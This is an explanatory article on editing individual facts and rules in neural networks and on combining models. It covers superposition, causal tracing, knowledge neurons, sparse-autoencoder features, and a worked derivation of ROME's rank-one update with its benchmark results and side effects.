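# Editing individual learned rules in neural networks and composing knowledge from separate sources

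## What it means to edit or combine what a network has learned

Model editing changes one piece of what a trained neural network knows or does while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. Model merging combines the weights of several trained networks into one. Researchers do both to avoid retraining, since large language models are expensive to train and their knowledge goes out of date. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) traces editing as a research problem to 2020 work by Sinitsin and colleagues, who wanted to correct a model's mistake on a single example without disturbing its other answers. Training a little more on the corrected example tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages older skills.

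A neural network holds what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and has no separate entries to correct like a database's row for a country's capital. ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* argues that a fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location has no specific spot in a network and instead emerges from many transformations acting together. If so, anyone who wants to edit the fact must first decide what counts as a part of the network.

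### Inside a transformer

Most research on editing concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. For example, the small model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained for their experiments in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has four layers, a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and about 67 million weights.

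For each token the model looks up a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions. Its attention part compares the current position with earlier ones and brings over a weighted mix of information from them. Its MLP layer then processes each position separately:

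MLP(x) = W_out · GELU(W_in · x)

The matrix W_in turns the 768 numbers of the stream into 3,072. GELU, a smooth function, then passes large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. Each of the 3,072 resulting numbers is the activation of one neuron. W_out turns these activations back into 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the scores into probabilities.

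Apart from the matrices at its two ends, this model has 24 weight matrices, four for attention and two for the MLP in each layer. Each maps an input vector to an output vector, which is why many editing methods treat a layer as a memory. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) describes this memory as a set of stored pairs, in which an input vector, the key k, should produce an output vector, the value v. The matrix W minimizes the total error Σ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² over all the pairs. (These keys and values are different from the ones in attention.) Correcting a fact then means changing W so that one key produces a new value and the other keys still produce their old ones. ROME, a widely used editing method, does this by adding a rank-one matrix to one MLP layer.

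### One matrix, many sums

A rank-one matrix is the product uvᵀ of two vectors, u and v. Applied to an input x, it gives u·(vᵀx), which is u scaled by how far x points along v. This is about the simplest operation that a piece of a weight matrix can perform. Any weight matrix is a sum of such pieces, but the same matrix can be split into them in infinitely many ways.

Take a toy layer with two inputs, "Nigeria" and "Ghana", and two outputs, "Lagos" and "Accra" (the model learned from old text, and Nigeria has since moved its capital). The layer's matrix is the identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One way to split it has a part for each country: the first part reads "Nigeria" and writes "Lagos", and its partner reads "Ghana" and writes "Accra". But the same matrix is also

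½ [1 1; 1 1] + ½ [1 −1; −1 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. Here one part reads "Nigeria or Ghana" and writes a blend of both cities, while the other reads the difference between the countries and writes the difference between the cities. Both sums are exact, and the layer behaves identically under either description. Yet someone who wants to move Nigeria's capital can do it with the country-by-country split by rewriting one part. With the blended split, rewriting either part on its own also moves Ghana's.

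If W = UVᵀ, with the writing vectors as columns of U and the reading vectors as columns of V, then W = (UR)(R⁻¹Vᵀ) for every invertible matrix R, and each R gives a different set of parts. The standard factorization, the singular value decomposition, narrows the choice by requiring the reading directions to be at right angles to one another, and the writing directions likewise. Both splits of the toy layer meet that requirement, so it cannot pick out the useful one. Algebra alone does not determine which split reflects what the network learned, so the choice must also depend on the network's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues use each part's effect on the final output. They also allow more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, because a network may hold more items than it has dimensions.

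### Superposition

Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, so a neuron may not be a natural part of the network even though the architecture supplies it ready-made. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built toy networks in which they could fully explain polysemanticity as a result of superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as representing more sparse features than a network has neurons, by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and it is sparse if most inputs lack it.

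A flat plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can fit three features if they point 120 degrees apart. Each feature then overlaps with the other two, which does little harm as long as they seldom appear together. With 768 dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller, and there can be far more than 768 nearly perpendicular directions. The same essay points out that neurons can also have mixed meanings when features are exactly perpendicular to one another but rotated away from the neurons, so a neuron with mixed meanings does not prove that features overlap.

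Because of this overlap, an edit meant for one feature can also affect others. Suppose an edit adds uvᵀ to a weight matrix so that the feature along v triggers a new output u. An unrelated feature whose direction has an overlap of 0.1 with v now also triggers a tenth of that output. This is interference, where one change damages what another part of the network computes. Single weights are even worse targets for editing than neurons, because a weight helps process every feature that has some component along its input coordinate, and under superposition that can be most of them.

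Researchers disagree about how poor a unit the neuron is. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a few active features out of many. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and argued that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function (a pole is a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately), and about 7% have two related ones. Cammarata also reinterprets a famous image-model neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts as a detector of V-shaped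 contours, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, answered that Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee understanding all of it.

Even if Cammarata is right, an editor's problem is smaller but not solved. The audit counts how many functions one neuron has, but an editor also needs to know how many neurons share one function. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, studied this in transformers designed to have readable units. Features tied to particular tokens sat on single units, while abstract concepts were spread over many units, and over more of them in deeper layers. If a thousand single-function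 neurons each contribute a little to the answer "Lagos", rewriting one of them will not change the answer.

### Four tests of an edit, and a measure of side effects

Nigeria moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja in 1991. Take a model that still answers "Lagos", and an edit meant to correct it.

Reliability means that the edited model answers "Abuja" to the exact question used in the edit. Mazzia and colleagues write this as f_e(x_e) = y_e, where f_e is the edited model and (x_e, y_e) is the edited question and its new answer. Generalization, which they call generality, requires the same answer across a neighbourhood of similar questions, such as "Nigeria's seat of government is in". Locality requires answers outside the neighbourhood to stay the same. The model should still answer that the capital of Ghana is Accra and, in a harder case, that the largest city in Nigeria is Lagos. An edit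 that makes the model answer "Abuja" to anything about Nigerian cities would satisfy reliability and generalization but fail locality.

Portability asks whether the change carries over to reasoning that depends on it. A user who asks in which city a new ambassador to Nigeria will work should now get "Abuja". That question is no paraphrase of the original, so generalization does not cover it. Worse, a locality test that takes the old model's answers as its standard would count the correct new answer as damage. Where the neighbourhood of a fact ends is a judgement about the world, and the formulas leave it to whoever builds the test. (The fourth property in the survey by Mazzia and colleagues is efficiency, meaning low cost in computation and memory.)

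For locality the survey's score is drawdown, the share of test accuracy that editing destroys. A model that falls from 80% correct to 76% has a drawdown of 0.05. Accuracy is a coarse instrument, though, because a model can keep all its top answers while its probabilities shift underneath them. KL divergence picks up those shifts. For one prediction it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t))

where P(t) is the original model's probability for token t, Q(t) is the edited model's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. With natural logarithms, a change from even odds between two tokens to 57 against 43 gives a divergence of about 0.01, and a change from even odds to 90 against 10 gives about 0.51.

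Such figures are usually averages over many tokens, and a low average can hide a few large changes, so the choice of tokens matters. For one edit, Bushnaq and colleagues measure the change both on the 20 tokens either side of each place where the edited part matters and on tokens from the whole dataset where it does not. KL divergence also can't distinguish a harmless change of wording from a new falsehood, because it measures only how much the predictions changed.

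### Three things called a rule

The literature uses "rule" for things of very different sizes, so a result about the smallest can easily be mistaken for a result about the largest. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* uses "prediction rule" to mean a single association between one key and one value. In one of its examples, an image classifier struggles with cars that have wooden wheels, so researchers link the feature "wooden wheels" to the activations for "car".

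*WeightCode* (2026) uses "rule" to mean a general statement. In one test, a network that follows written commands has seen "around" only with "left", and the researchers write the meaning of "around right" into its weights for every command that contains the phrase. Changing only Nigeria's capital would not be editing a rule in this sense, but changing how the network links countries to capitals in general would be closer. ICLR Blogposts likewise separate local rewrites from edits to a whole relation.

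In the third usage, a rule is a part of the network's computation. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a system in which a number σ(i, j) measures how strongly fact i implies fact j. A belief X(i) in fact i adds X(i)·σ(i, j) to the belief in fact j, and the trained weights act as a fixed set of such rules. People may not be able to put such a rule into words. "Mechanism" is a better name for it, which leaves "rule" for knowledge that covers many cases. Rules, mechanisms and associations don't correspond one to one, since a rule may depend on many mechanisms and a mechanism may serve thousands of associations.

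### The transparent factorization claim

Transparent factorization means writing a network's weights as a combination of parts that each have one readable role. The claim is that people could edit a network in this form part by part, and could join its parts with those of other networks. For that to be true, three conditions have to hold:

1. The parts add up to the network.
2. Each part has a role that a person can read.
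3. Changing or adding one part leaves the work of the others intact.

Adding a remainder Δ makes any proposed set of parts sum to the weight matrix W, so that W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ + Δ. The test of the parts is whether the network still works without Δ, and Bushnaq and colleagues train their parts with that aim.

For a part of a network to be readable, an editor must be able to tell both what activates it and what it then outputs. Oskin measured these separately and found that most of the MLP units were selective detectors, but only about half had outputs that matched any recognizable category of words.

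Bushnaq and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that a factorization can satisfy both of these conditions and still be worthless. For every training example, one could invent a part that reproduces the network's output on that example alone, then add a remainder to make the sum correct. Each part would have a clear role, but together they would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network computes. To rule this out, the researchers require that any combination of the parts that a given input does not need can be removed without changing the output.

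*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a small editing experiment on two rank-one parts found in a 12-block transformer. One part is responsible for completing "import numpy as" with "np", and the other for completing "import pandas as" with "pd". When the researchers swapped what the two parts write, the model gave each library the other's abbreviation. When they removed both parts, the model lost both completions, but its predictions on other text stayed within a KL divergence of 0.01 of the original model's.

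Adding a part from another network requires more than this. Two networks that start from different random weights won't necessarily use the same direction to represent the same thing, so a part that detects "Nigeria" in one may not detect anything in particular in the other.

Several groups have claimed, at different scales, that what a network has learned can be edited or combined. In 2022 *Factorizing Knowledge in Neural Networks* proposed splitting a pretrained network into "factor networks", each a whole network for one task, which could be assembled like Lego bricks without further training. Goodfire's researchers work with pieces of weight matrices, which they extract by parameter decomposition, a family of methods for splitting weights after training. They then edit the pieces without any training. Oskin builds readable units into the network from the start, and names bilinear MLPs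 and Backpack models among the forerunners. Bilinear MLPs drop the nonlinear function so that researchers can recover the interactions from the weights alone. Backpack models represent each token as a combination of readable "sense" vectors.

Kosowski and colleagues combined two translation models by placing their neurons side by side in one larger model, and on that basis describe models as "composable computer programs". *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* also makes the comparison with programs. It describes the hope of reading a network's weights as a description that holds in every context, and treats superposition as the main obstacle.

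## Finding where a piece of knowledge is stored

Many editing methods change only one or a few weight matrices, so an editor first has to choose which. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers developed the main methods for locating a fact, using models that are small by today's standards. Their work suggested that facts are stored in the MLP layers, mostly near the middle of the network. Later studies partly support this, but also suggest that knowing where a fact is stored helps with editing it much less than one would expect.

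### MLP layers as memories

An MLP layer's formula can be written neuron by neuron. Each neuron i has a vector of incoming weights kᵢ and a vector of outgoing weights vᵢ, and the layer computes

MLP(x) = Σ f(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

where f is the nonlinear function. If the input x points along kᵢ, the neuron activates and adds a multiple of vᵢ to the residual stream. In this reading every neuron is a small memory, with kᵢ as its key and vᵢ as its value.

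Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested whether people could interpret these keys and values. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 texts and found at least one for every neuron. Texts for neurons in the lower layers often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while those for neurons in the upper layers more often shared a topic, such as TV shows.

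The researchers read a value by multiplying it by the matrix that turns the final stream into word scores. This shows which words the neuron makes more likely. They then compared the value's highest-scoring word with the word that came next in the text that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

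This is good evidence that neurons detect patterns in text and that some of them promote a likely next word. It is weaker evidence that they store facts, since one of the patterns, "ends with a time range", is not a fact. The layer also combines many neurons' outputs instead of looking up one entry at a time. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it.

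### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), looked for facts more directly. Their method, causal tracing, damages the model's view of the subject and then tests which internal states repair the answer:

1. Run the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save the hidden state, meaning the residual stream's vector, at every token and layer. The model predicts "Seattle".
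2. Run the prompt again, but add random noise to the embeddings (the starting vectors) of the subject's tokens. The model now usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved state at one token and one layer. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Record how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns, then do the same for every other token and layer.

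The researchers ran this on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, already knew. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a loss of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a state at the last token of the prompt, in the last layers, recovered much of the loss, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there. There was also an unexpected peak at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the loss.

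They then restored only what the MLP layers had added to the stream, or only what attention had added. At the last subject token, the MLP additions recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention additions 1.6. These figures come from restoring ten consecutive layers at a time, because restoring a single MLP layer's addition did almost nothing. Even in this experiment, the information seemed to build up over several layers.

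Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in later layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They tested the idea by using ROME to write new facts into a single middle layer. The traces looked similar in two smaller GPT-2 models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though the peak layer varied. Some facts didn't fit the pattern; for "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last word.

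Researchers still use the method on newer models. *Moir* (2026) applied it to six model configurations to choose which layers to edit, and found that instruction tuning moved the peak in Qwen3 from layer 8 to layer 14. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to trace a model's yes-or-no judgement of whether it knows the answer. The signal for this judgement was strongest about two-thirds of the way through Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, compared with about one-third for the facts in the ROME work.

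The layer where a single fact appears to be stored, though, can depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link from the Eiffel Tower to Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on which of three sentences led up to "Paris". This gives little guidance to someone who must choose one layer to edit.

### Knowledge neurons

Causal tracing identifies a range of layers, each with thousands of neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues had already tried to narrow a fact's location to a handful of neurons. They gave BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

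To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its actual value w̄ and added up the effect on P, the probability of the right answer:

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

If the other neurons stay fixed, this equals P(w̄) − P(0), the amount the probability would fall if this neuron were set to zero. The researchers approximated the integral in 20 steps. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score. They then compared several wordings of the same fact and kept only the neurons that recurred in most of them, to weed out neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words.

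This left an average of 4.1 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in BERT's top layers. The number is small partly by choice, since the researchers first required a neuron to recur in 70% of the wordings, then adjusted that threshold until the average fell between two and five. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons picked only for their high activation lowered the probability by only 1.5%. When the researchers changed the outgoing weights of about four knowledge neurons to favour a new answer, it became the model's top prediction 34.4% of the time. Making the same change to random neurons never had this effect.

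Switching off those four neurons reduced the fact's probability by only 29%, which suggests that they don't hold the whole fact. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same search on grammar and traced the difference between singular words ("this", "that") and plural ones ("these", "those") to two neurons in BERT. Manipulating such neurons shifted the probabilities but had only a limited effect on the model's top answer. They concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Their grammar result shows that the search isn't specific to facts. But a model could store both grammar and facts in its MLP layers, and whether a pattern counts as knowledge is partly a matter of definition.

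### From neurons to features

Superposition is one possible reason why single neurons have such modest effects. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) note that Gemma-2 2B has about 240,000 MLP neurons (26 layers of 9,216) but was trained on roughly 2 trillion tokens of text. If each fact is spread over shared neurons, switching off enough of them to remove one fact will damage others too.

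Sparse autoencoders are supposed to untangle this overlap. They expand an activation vector x into a much longer list of features f and then rebuild it as x̂. In the version that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero on any given input. Chen and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B and 9B. To remove a feature, they encoded an activation, set the feature to zero, decoded the result and put it back into the model.

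Removing the features most active for a fact cut the probability of the right answer by about 85%, nearly twice the effect of removing knowledge neurons. Removing just one feature cut it by about 60%, three times the effect of removing one neuron. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of features, because they are for features of the residual stream, which combines the output of all earlier layers. Features of the MLP activations are a fairer comparison, and their effect was about 10% smaller but still much larger than that of the neurons.

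The features were also easier to interpret than neurons. When a language model predicted where each unit would activate, its predictions correlated with the unit's actual activations at about 0.6 for features, roughly four times the correlation for neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a smaller gap.

An autoencoder finds these features in the model's activations, but a permanent edit has to change the model's weights. Chen and colleagues tested a way to link the two by teaching the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as Social Security numbers, and then trying to erase them. For each relevant feature, they found the MLP weights it involved most and set them to zero. The models then failed to give the private fact about 80% of the time, compared with 65% when the researchers erased whole neurons. On rephrased questions,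 the failure rates were about 70% and 25%. The models also answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly after the feature-based edit, compared with 20% after the neuron-based one.

Features helped a lot, but the edits were still far from clean. Chen and colleagues call their method for mapping features back to weights suboptimal and say a better one probably needs new algorithms. Parameter decomposition avoids this mapping by splitting the weights themselves into subcomponents.

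### Does the location say where to edit?

All these methods make it natural to assume that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J had learned. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP layers. They also used ROME to write in a false answer at each of nine layers separately, and recorded how well each edit worked.

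Both results are on a scale where 1 is the most an intervention could achieve. For example, noise lowered GPT-J's probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 on a Space Needle prompt, so a restored state that brought it back to 0.46 would score about 0.5. An edit's score was likewise the share of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved.

Edits at a layer generally worked no better for the facts that tracing located there, contrary to the assumption. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits at the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally target also worked for many facts for which tracing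 peaked well outside those layers.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so this test left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held when the researchers scored edits on paraphrases and on neighbouring facts, and when they used another model, another dataset and another way of locating facts. They also tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening one, with four editing methods. Success varied more in these tests, and the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of that variation on average. Tracing explained at most another 3.2%. It helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, which is nearly the same as the tracing experiment.

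Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at a layer other than the one that stores the fact because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture, that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact, and cited evidence that a transformer's layers can be swapped with little effect. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, so they would find their own hypothesis surprising if true.

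They also argue that tracing shows where information about the answer is present while the model runs, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Edits in many places may work, and the best place need not be where tracing finds the information.

The mismatch also weakens the argument that a successful edit shows where knowledge is stored. Dai and colleagues and Meng and colleagues supported their claims about location by changing the model there and showing that its answers changed. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted alignment training to find the best edit to a model's internal representations at a chosen location. In their example, the best edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little evidence that the knowledge was stored at the edited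 location.

Later work has mostly supported Hase and colleagues. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up that found the same result in more models and test settings, and uses gradients instead of tracing to choose which layer to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, the rank correlation between tracing and edit success was 0.98 in one such model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream. The LLaDA result is compatible with the earlier finding because it compares layers with one another, while Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing could tell one fact from another at the same layer. Tracing may find a good default layer in some models but reveal little about where to edit a particular fact.

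### Concentrated or spread out?

The strongest recent evidence for localization concerns people and places rather than single facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for "entity cells", neurons that activate strongly and consistently when a prompt mentions a given entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top candidate was in the first six layers for 99% of 200 popular entities. Multiplying the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3 cut the model's recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.123 and left its score for Donald Trump at 0.996. By the researchers' criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons were selective in this way.

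They also inserted entities by replacing the name in a question with "X", giving that position an average entity vector, and activating one neuron. Among 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, activating the correct entity's neuron put the right answer in the top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for another entity's neuron. They also found the same Obama neuron for most misspellings of the name.

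That is impressive for a single neuron, but the causal evidence was weaker in the other six models. An entity cell is also too broad a target for most edits, because someone who wants to correct Obama's birthplace doesn't want to change everything else the model knows about him.

Processing seems to be more spread out after the model recognizes the entity. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested which layers must process a name before the model can give a fact about it. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's representation through a chosen set of layers and filled the skipped layers with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still output "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

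Across 2,000 facts per model, the shortest sets Hochman and colleagues found averaged about five layers in Llama 3.1 8B and seven in Qwen3 8B, and often skipped layers in between. For about 80% of facts, the search also found another set that worked, usually longer and deeper in the network. It is unclear whether the models use these alternative sets in normal operation. Hochman and colleagues suggest that their result explains the mismatch between tracing and editing, because if a fact needs several processing steps, an edit can succeed at any step the answer depends on, wherever the fact is stored.

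The parameters a model uses to recall a fact can depend on how someone asks for it. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 training checkpoints and tested the same facts as open questions, multiple-choice questions, true-or-false statements and other formats. If the model kept one copy of each fact, learning it in one format should make it available in every other format the model could already handle. This failed to happen in 47.9% of the cases they tested.

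In other models, the researchers then searched for small sets of neurons and attention heads that support one fact in one format. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing such a set lowered accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8%. The researchers had required the sets for different formats not to overlap, but the sets were almost separate even without this requirement. Someone who edits a model to correct a capital city using open questions may therefore leave the old answer in place for multiple-choice questions.

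## Rewriting one association with a rank-one change

The rank-one matrix that ROME adds to an MLP layer is the exact solution to a least-squares problem. Most of ROME's weaknesses come from the formula's inputs, especially the key.

Bau, Liu and colleagues introduced the method for image generators in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020). They treated a layer of the generator as a memory of key-value pairs and rewrote single entries. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) explains that a user could replace every dome in the generated images with a tree. Because the generator's layers were convolutional, Bau and colleagues had to search for the new weights numerically. Meng and colleagues applied the idea to an MLP layer's W_out, where a formula gives the new weights directly.

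### Deriving the update

Let the columns of a matrix K be the layer's stored keys, and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that the trained matrix W already minimizes the squared error ‖WK − V‖². At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

W KKᵀ = V Kᵀ

The edited matrix W′ should minimize the same error under one new condition, W′k* = v*. A Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ with one entry per output, builds the condition into the problem:

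L = ½‖W′K − V‖² − Λᵀ(W′k* − v*)

Setting the derivative with respect to W′ to zero gives

W′ KKᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from this one removes V. With C = KKᵀ, what remains is (W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. C is symmetric, so if it is also invertible,

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Putting this into the condition W′k* = v* then gives

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer now produces, and the denominator is a scalar. The update changes the layer's output along Λ, in proportion to the input's component along C⁻¹k*.

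The formula for W′ doesn't depend on the assumption that W minimizes ‖WK − V‖², which is doubtful because transformers aren't trained with that objective. For any initial W, the same W′ also minimizes ‖W′K − WK‖², the total change in the layer's outputs on the stored keys.

### Finding C, k* and v*

Nobody has a list of a layer's stored keys either, so Meng and colleagues estimated C, the covariance of the keys, from a sample. They ran Wikipedia articles through the model and collected 100,000 keys at the chosen layer, including every token, not only names. The scale of C doesn't affect W′.

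To get k* for an edit about Nigeria, ROME runs the model on short texts that end in "Nigeria" and reads the neurons' activations at the last token of the name. It averages the activations over 20 texts with different random openings, so the key does not depend on any one context. Without the random openings, ROME's overall score in GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

ROME finds v* by gradient descent, without changing the weights. It replaces the layer's output at the last token of "Nigeria" with a trial vector, then adjusts that vector until the model completes "The capital of Nigeria is" with "Abuja". A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Nigeria is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats Nigeria as a country. The search takes at most 20 steps, and a whole edit took about two seconds on one GPU.

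### Which inputs absorb the change

A layer with two inputs shows what C does. Let W be the identity and C = diag(4, 1), as if the layer had stored the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once. The edit concerns k* = (1, 1), which now produces (1, 1) and should produce v* = (1, 3). Then

C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1)

(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 1.25

Λ = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6)

Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ = [0 0; 0.4 1.6]

The new matrix sends (1, 1) to (1, 3), as required. It also moves the output for the common key (1, 0) by 0.4 and the output for the rare key (0, 1) by 1.6. If C were the identity, the update would be [0 0; 1 1], and both outputs would move by 1.

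With the common key counted four times, the total squared disturbance is 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2 with the true C, and 4 + 1 = 5 with the identity. ROME's formula thus lowers the total by shifting the disturbance onto rare inputs. In a language model, these are inputs whose keys point in directions that seldom occur in the Wikipedia sample. Damage to these inputs will barely change an average over ordinary text, such as a mean KL divergence.

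For any key k, the formula changes the layer's output by

(v* − Wk*) · (kᵀC⁻¹k*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The first factor is the full change the editor wanted for k*. The second is the share of that change that k receives, which is 0.2 for the common key in the example and 0.8 for the rare one. An ideal edit would give a share of one to every wording of the edited fact and zero to everything else. A layer stores far more keys than it has dimensions, so the edit can't give every other key a share of exactly zero.

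### ROME's original results

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that they compiled, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The specificity test asks about other subjects for which the old answer is correct, and there the true answer should stay ahead. In GPT-2 XL the scores, in percent, were:

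| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND (a second network predicts the weight change) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every method in the table could insert the statement, but only ROME also did well on both of the other tests. In GPT-J, its scores on the three tests were 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9. On zsRE, an older set of questions, ROME answered 88.1% of paraphrases correctly, while a version of MEND trained on that kind of question answered 99.3%. Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from edited models. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's texts as more consistent with the new fact than those from limited fine-tuning, though they found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

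These results are from 2022 and from small models. The specificity test changed the subject and kept the relation, so it didn't measure whether an edit altered other facts about the edited subject. One published text sample suggests that it may have. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

### Why the edit attaches to the subject

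In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed a model's answer for the next host city of the Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles. The edited model should still answer that the Games take place every four years. But after edits with ROME or MEMIT, models tended to give the new answer to questions about other relations too. The researchers also changed the occupation of the American actress Jean Smart to cello teacher. The ROME-edited model then gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic, and the MEMIT-edited one gave Hungary.

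The cause is that ROME obtains k* from texts that end with the subject, after a random opening, so the key contains "the Olympic Games" but nothing about host cities. Adding the relation after the name wouldn't help, because attention in these models runs only backwards and the state at the subject's last token can't depend on later words. The new host city enters only through v*, which the layer now outputs whenever the subject appears in the input. A question about how often the Games take place has nearly the same key as the edited one, so the formula applies nearly the whole change to it.

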